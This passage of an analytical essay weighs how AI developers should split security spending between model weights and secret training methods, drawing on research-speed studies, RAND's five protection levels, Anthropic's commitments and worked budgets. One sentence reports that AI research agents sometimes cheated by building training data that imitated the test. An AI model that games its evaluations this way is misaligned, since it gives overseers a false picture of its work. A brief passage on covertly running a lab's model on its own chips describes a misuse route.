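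This could change quickly. In September Anthropic began publishing regular measures of how much of its research AI performs (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was by then leading 26% of the work. In an earlier internal test, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

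### Experiments that cost less

TasteVal is especially relevant to a rival short of chips because it measures how much computing a good researcher saves on experiments. In each run, the model being tested planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the planning, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

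Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

At that rate, a model four months ahead of the best free one would be about 2.5 times as efficient. By Greenblatt's formula, stealing it would help the rival as much as having 2.5 times the research compute, which would make its research 1.5 times as fast. Over four months, the rival would gain two extra months of progress, still a third of what the recipe would give it.

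Even two months is probably too generous. Each TasteVal task came with a quick, reliable way to score solutions, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, though the drop wasn't statistically significant and the experts were never tested without the scoring method. The quality of the models' final solutions has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

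The efficiency figure also measures time saved on one chip. A researcher who is twice as efficient gets the same result in half the time. This isn't quite the same as having twice as many chips, because some experiments need a large cluster.

A thief might replace some experiments with more thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the confidence interval included no gain. They also found that models are getting better at predicting experiment results. The best have closed about half the gap between guessing that a score won't change and the most accurate prediction possible. A model that could predict which experiments would fail could give a rival some of what it would otherwise have to learn from the leader's stolen records. Both options need inference chips more than training chips, which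 would suit a Chinese developer if its hardware improves faster at running models than at training them.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Chen and colleagues found that AI agents could already do useful research on post-training. Five agents at a time searched for ways to reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour in a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one, taking about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

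But the researchers each had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Humans had also chosen the problems and the tests. The agents sometimes cheated, for instance by building training data that imitated the test. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they found, which were 2.4% of the total.

This kind of research is probably the most useful to a thief with few chips, because it needs little compute and the results can be used directly to make a better model. However, open-weight models are good enough for some of it, and even Opus 4.8, which powered these agents, wasn't a restricted model.

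In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks like these and open-ended research. They had leading AI agents write research papers on AI without a fixed target, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast AI changes society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt.

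Their argument about adaptation is mainly about society at large, and an AI lab can reorganise faster than a hospital or a court. A rival that stole the weights would still have to do some adapting. Anthropic's staff have had years to learn which jobs to give Claude and how to check its work. The rival would start with less experience of the model, though a company that already used AI agents heavily would learn quickly.

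Tests on small budgets may also overstate how good AI agents are at research. An agent that makes more progress than a person with the first $1,000 may have run out of good ideas by the time it has spent $100,000. If so, running thousands of copies would help both the leader and the thief less than the early results suggest.

### When the weights become more valuable

Stolen weights help a rival's research more than stolen training methods when the extra research speed they provide, multiplied by the time the thief has the model to itself, exceeds the leader's lead in methods. With four months of exclusive use and a six-month lead, the rival's research must become 2.5 times as fast. By the same formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and an equal staff would need a model that made the leader about eight times as fast. A rival with half the leader's compute, like China in *AI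 2027*, would need one that made the leader about 3.5 times as fast.

Exclusive use could last longer than four months. A lab with a powerful AI researcher might keep it private, as OpenBrain does, and open-weight developers might take longer to match it. If a model stayed exclusive for a year, a speed-up of 1.5 times would be enough for the rival.

A rival that already has the leader's secrets gains more from stealing the weights than from stealing the methods again. Suppose an ongoing leak keeps the rival's methods only one month behind the leader's. Stealing the latest methods would then gain it one month of progress. If the leader's model had made the leader's research three times as fast, stealing that model would gain the rival more than a month of progress within four months, even if it could run only a tenth as many copies. *AI 2027* describes a similar situation, in which China steals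 secrets for years before it goes after the weights.

There is therefore a good case for switching to protecting weights before secrets as research speeds up. By the time AI makes research ten times as fast, a developer would want its weights to be safe from the most determined attack a state could mount, and its secrets to be equally safe soon afterwards. How much a rival would gain from stolen weights depends heavily on what "ten times" measures. If AI makes a lab's progress ten times as fast, stolen weights would triple the hypothetical rival's pace. If AI only multiplies the lab's labour by ten, the lab's progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast, and stolen weights would speed up the rival by about 40%.

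Secrets would need the same protection soon afterwards because they would also become more valuable. If better methods normally make training six times as efficient each year, a lab working at ten times the usual pace would make its training about 4.5 times as efficient in a month. A one-month lead in methods would then be worth more than a six-month lead is now. A rival that stole those methods could also use them without running the experiments behind them. Stolen weights would be worth more only if the rival had enough chips to make comparable discoveries itself.

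Progress that fast probably wouldn't last. *AI 2027* gives an example in which training costs would halve only five to ten more times before methods reached their limits. If ten halvings would normally take ten years, a leader working at 25 times the usual pace would finish in under five months, and a thief at 10 times the pace would finish in a year. After that, neither would have much to gain from the other's methods, and the one with more chips would be ahead.

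An attacker with access to the leader's own systems might not need to steal the weights or the training methods. If it could secretly run the model on the leader's chips, it could have the model do research or design weapons without a large cluster of its own. A lab running hundreds of thousands of copies might find it hard to notice a few thousand working for someone else.

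## How should defenders divide their effort between weights and secrets?

An asset's value alone doesn't tell a developer how much to spend on guarding it. If a valuable secret will leak whatever the company does, money spent on protecting it is wasted. The developer should spend where each dollar most reduces its expected loss, which is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm the theft would do:

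return on a measure = (fall in the chance of theft × loss from the theft) / cost of the measure

The cost includes any research time the measure wastes. If a measure protects both weights and secrets, the developer adds the two benefits together.

Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if someone stole its weights and $1 billion if someone stole its methods. Spending $10 million to cut the chance of losing the weights from 20% to 10% reduces the expected loss by $50 million. If the same money cuts the chance of losing the methods only from 90% to 88%, it reduces the expected loss by $20 million. In this case the developer should protect the weights first, even though losing the methods would cost it twice as much.

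An even split can also be wasteful. If a thief has two independent routes to an asset, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%. Blocking one route reduces this to 50%, and blocking both reduces it to zero. The second block lowers the chance of theft by twice as much as the first, so fully securing one asset can be better than half-securing two.

Expert ratings show that a security project's importance and cost-effectiveness can differ widely. For *AI Security Priorities*, 14 experts rated the importance of proposed projects and seven others estimated the effort. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by effort, then divided the result by one plus the number of existing projects with the same aim. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights scored 35.5 for importance but 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Government background checks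 for sensitive staff scored 24.2 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness, 16 times the module's score.

That formula gives neglected ideas higher scores, so it suits a funder looking for a new project better than a company deciding what to buy. None of the 20 proposals with published scores is specifically about secret training methods, though background checks would help protect those methods.

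### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

Dean's April 2025 security forecast for *AI 2027* def defines separate security levels for weights and secrets. A company at a given level for weights has a 95% chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. A company at the same level for secrets has a 95% chance of stopping that class of attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of the past month's research.

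A thief would therefore need to move about two terabytes a month to steal weights, but only one kilobyte to steal secrets. That is a two-billionfold difference, not the roughly millionfold one Dean gives. If a company's controls limited an intruder to one gigabyte a day, copying the secrets would take less than a tenth of a second, while copying the weights would take about five and a half years, by which time they would be worthless.

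Limits on outgoing data protect weights well but do almost nothing to protect secrets. Dean thought that the roughly 1,000 people with access to the leading American company's secrets could probably reproduce them from memory. He suggested that even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might get an attacker something important.

A company can reduce this risk by telling fewer people. Dean assumed that between 0.5% and 1% of the American staff with access were leaking to the other side, a rate he based partly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one. The chance is 87% for a group of 200 and 26% for a group of 30. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

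Dean expected the leading American company to cut the number of people with access to about 100 by the end of 2027, as AI took over more of the research. Even so, he forecast that its secrets would not reach the highest security level until 2028.

### RAND's five levels for secrets

RAND's July 2026 study describes in more detail what protecting secrets would involve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal secrets. Of these methods, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and most of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in conversation.

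The study sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker and budget for one operation | Main protection for secrets | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur, up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption, intrusion detection | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hacker, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Little |
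| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Intelligence agency's standard operation, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks | Severe |
| 5 | Top state's highest-priority operation, up to $1 billion | Physically separate facilities and staff | Extreme |

Protecting secrets at a given security level requires protecting weights at that level too. Many attacks, such as exploiting software flaws, threaten both, and stolen weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level four and its secrets at level two, as in RAND's example, but the reverse would make little sense.

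Compartmentalisation is central to RAND's approach. A company can't keep all its secrets in one place, but it can limit how many any one person or laptop holds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level two, the other team's leader sends a summary instead. At level three, the summary goes through a logged channel, and software flags unusual requests. At level four, two people must approve the transfer, and the researcher's copy carries a hidden mark to identify it if it leaks. At level five, she doesn't know who works on the other team, and staff carry the summary between buildings on a storage device.

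The top two levels would also restrict how researchers live and work. At level four, researchers would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report relationships, and the company would review their publications. Level four also forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, so a lab would have to host its own. At level five, researchers could not work remotely and might have to live on site. They also could not belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this limit particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

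The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels, compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these essential against states, while some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. They also disagreed about whether the strictest measures justify the lost productivity, though few disputed that the measures would be both effective and costly. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the panel knew far less about how isolation affects a lab's work than about stopping spies.

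RAND doesn't rank weights and secrets overall or prioritize the measures within each level. It leaves companies to decide which secrets to protect and from whom.

### Which should come first?

The main argument for putting secrets first is that they are already leaking and a company can't take them back. In June 2024, Situational Awareness warned that American labs would irreversibly leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and its most important method, training models to reason, reached China. But DeepSeek published its own version seven months after the warning, and there is no public evidence that it stole the method, so better security at OpenAI might not have delayed DeepSeek much.

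Aschenbrenner disagreed with people who think secrets are impossible to keep, arguing that some companies already keep them. People at trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's entire advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. His argument is fair for ordinary commercial espionage but weaker for theft by a foreign intelligence agency, which can threaten people.

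Others would put weights first because they are easier to defend than secrets and because a thief can misuse a stolen model immediately. This is a strong argument for a restricted model with dangerous abilities or one that greatly speeds up AI research. It is much weaker for an ordinary model that will have a free equivalent in four months, because ease of defense alone doesn't justify spending a lot on it.

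A third policy is to start on both now, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years. Dean expected the move from level three to level five for weights to take about a year even with urgent government help. A company can plan the buildings and start vetting long before it imposes the strictest rules on researchers. It may pay for some protection it never needs, but vetting protects both weights and secrets, whichever turns out to matter more. Aschenbrenner also argued that a sudden crackdown later would disrupt research more than gradual tightening.

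The last option is less secrecy. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists wanted to keep their results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, but Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that people today disagree strongly about whether to spread or restrict methods that improve AI in general.

Secrecy may also make international agreements harder. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want strong security for both weights and secrets, and think secrets are probably more neglected. But they ask whether tight security could do harm by preventing countries from seeing each other's AI projects. A government that can't see how far a rival has got may overestimate the rival's progress.

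A company can share what outsiders need to judge its safety without publishing its training methods, which is the best reply to advocates of openness. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that if the company removes important information from a public risk report on a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with only legally necessary redactions. This protects outside scrutiny, but it doesn't help academics who want to build on the methods. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make models both safer and more useful, so a company can't always share one benefit without the other.

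### Is a 10% slowdown worth it?

Many researchers object to tight security mainly because it slows them down. Aschenbrenner answered that American labs would be better off working at 90% of their normal speed and keeping their lead than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

A simple calculation supports him, provided the security works. Suppose a leader's methods are six months ahead, but an ongoing leak would cut that lead to one month. If tight security stops the leak but slows the leader's research by 10%, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress in a year and is still 4.8 months ahead. The slowdown would have to reach about 42% to leave it only one month ahead.

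The case is weaker if the security only partly works. If it slows the leak enough to keep the rival three months behind, a 17% slowdown in the leader's research would cancel the benefit within a year. The losses also accumulate. If the rival's own research continues at the leader's old pace, then after a little over four years even perfect security with a 10% slowdown would leave the leader worse off than the leak would.

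Aschenbrenner's 10% figure was only an example, and Barnett and Scher list the cost of protecting secrets as an open question. A company that accepts a slowdown alone may also fall behind domestic competitors that don't, so Aschenbrenner proposed that all American labs accept it together.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's public commitments cover weights much more than secrets. Its scaling policy, last revised in July 2026, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level four once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The policy cites the danger of misuse, including through stolen weights. Its recommendations don't mention the theft of training methods, which makes sense for a policy about catastrophic misuse.

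Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors don't. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as updated in October, sets out its own plans. By January 2027 the company wants central records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By July 2027 it aims to harden its systems considerably against attempts to compromise its weights and model training. Neither goal mentions secret methods, but both should help to protect them, at least from people who copy files.

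In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. The measurements would be more useful than Aschenbrenner's hypothetical 10%, but Anthropic has not published them.

Anthropic made non-binding plans in October 2024 to limit access to training techniques and settings according to each employee's role, as recorded on the page that lists changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also planned to monitor access to weights and other valuable intellectual property. But in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. This leaves a bigger gap for secrets than for weights, because an insider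 can carry secrets out in their head.

### Two worked budgets

This example applies the rule to two developers, using invented probabilities and security costs. The first spends $100 million a year on research and mainly faces criminals, who would demand a ransom or publish what they stole. It would lose $100 million if they stole its weights and $20 million if they stole its methods.

The second is the hypothetical leader, which spends $4.7 billion a year on experiments and other research. It faces a state whose developers use half as much compute, worth about $2.6 billion a year. The leader's recipe would save them 58% of that, or about $1.5 billion. By the earlier estimates, an ordinary model's weights would save them $167 million, and the theft of a restricted model would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. For the recipe and the ordinary model, the thief's saving is used as an estimate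 of the loss.

The costs in the table include lost research time. Each developer takes its first measure before considering the others.

| Developer and measure | Yearly cost | Chance of losing weights | Chance of losing methods | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facing criminals** | | | | |
| Basic security for everything | $3 million | 20% to 8% | 30% to 15% | $5.00 |
| Limits on copying weights | $2 million | 8% to 3% | No change | $2.50 |
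| Formal compartments (2% slowdown) | $3 million | No change | 15% to 8% | $0.50 |
| **Facing a state** | | | | |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | $40 million | 30% to 20% | 90% to 75% | $6.00 |
| Isolating an ordinary model's weights | $50 million | 20% to 5% | No change | $0.50 |
| Isolating a restricted model's weights | $50 million | 20% to 5% | No change | $3.00 |
| Strict compartments for all research (10% slowdown) | $570 million | No change | 75% to 40% | $0.90 |
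| Strict compartments for a tenth of research, covering half the methods' value | $67 million | No change | 75% to 40% for the covered methods | $3.90 |

The first developer should pay for basic security and limits on copying weights, and protect its secrets by informally sharing them only with people who need to know. The second should begin with vetting, then put its most valuable methods in strict compartments. It should isolate a model's weights only if the model is restricted.

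Strictly compartmentalizing all research would cost slightly more than it is worth, because the slowdown alone would cost $470 million. It would be worth the cost if it slowed research by less than about 9%, so measuring lost productivity reliably could change the decision.

To protect only a tenth of the research, defenders need to know which tenth matters most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that guarding a few obviously valuable secrets may not be enough. But even if the chosen tenth contained only a quarter of the methods' value, strict compartments would avoid about $2 of loss for every dollar spent on them.

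The second developer might not bear most of these losses. The $1.5 billion is what the rival saves, and much of the harm would fall on the developer's country. If the developer bore only a tenth of the loss from stolen methods, vetting would roughly pay for itself, but even the limited compartments would cost more than they saved. The developer would then have little commercial reason to build them unless a government helped pay or required its competitors to do the same.
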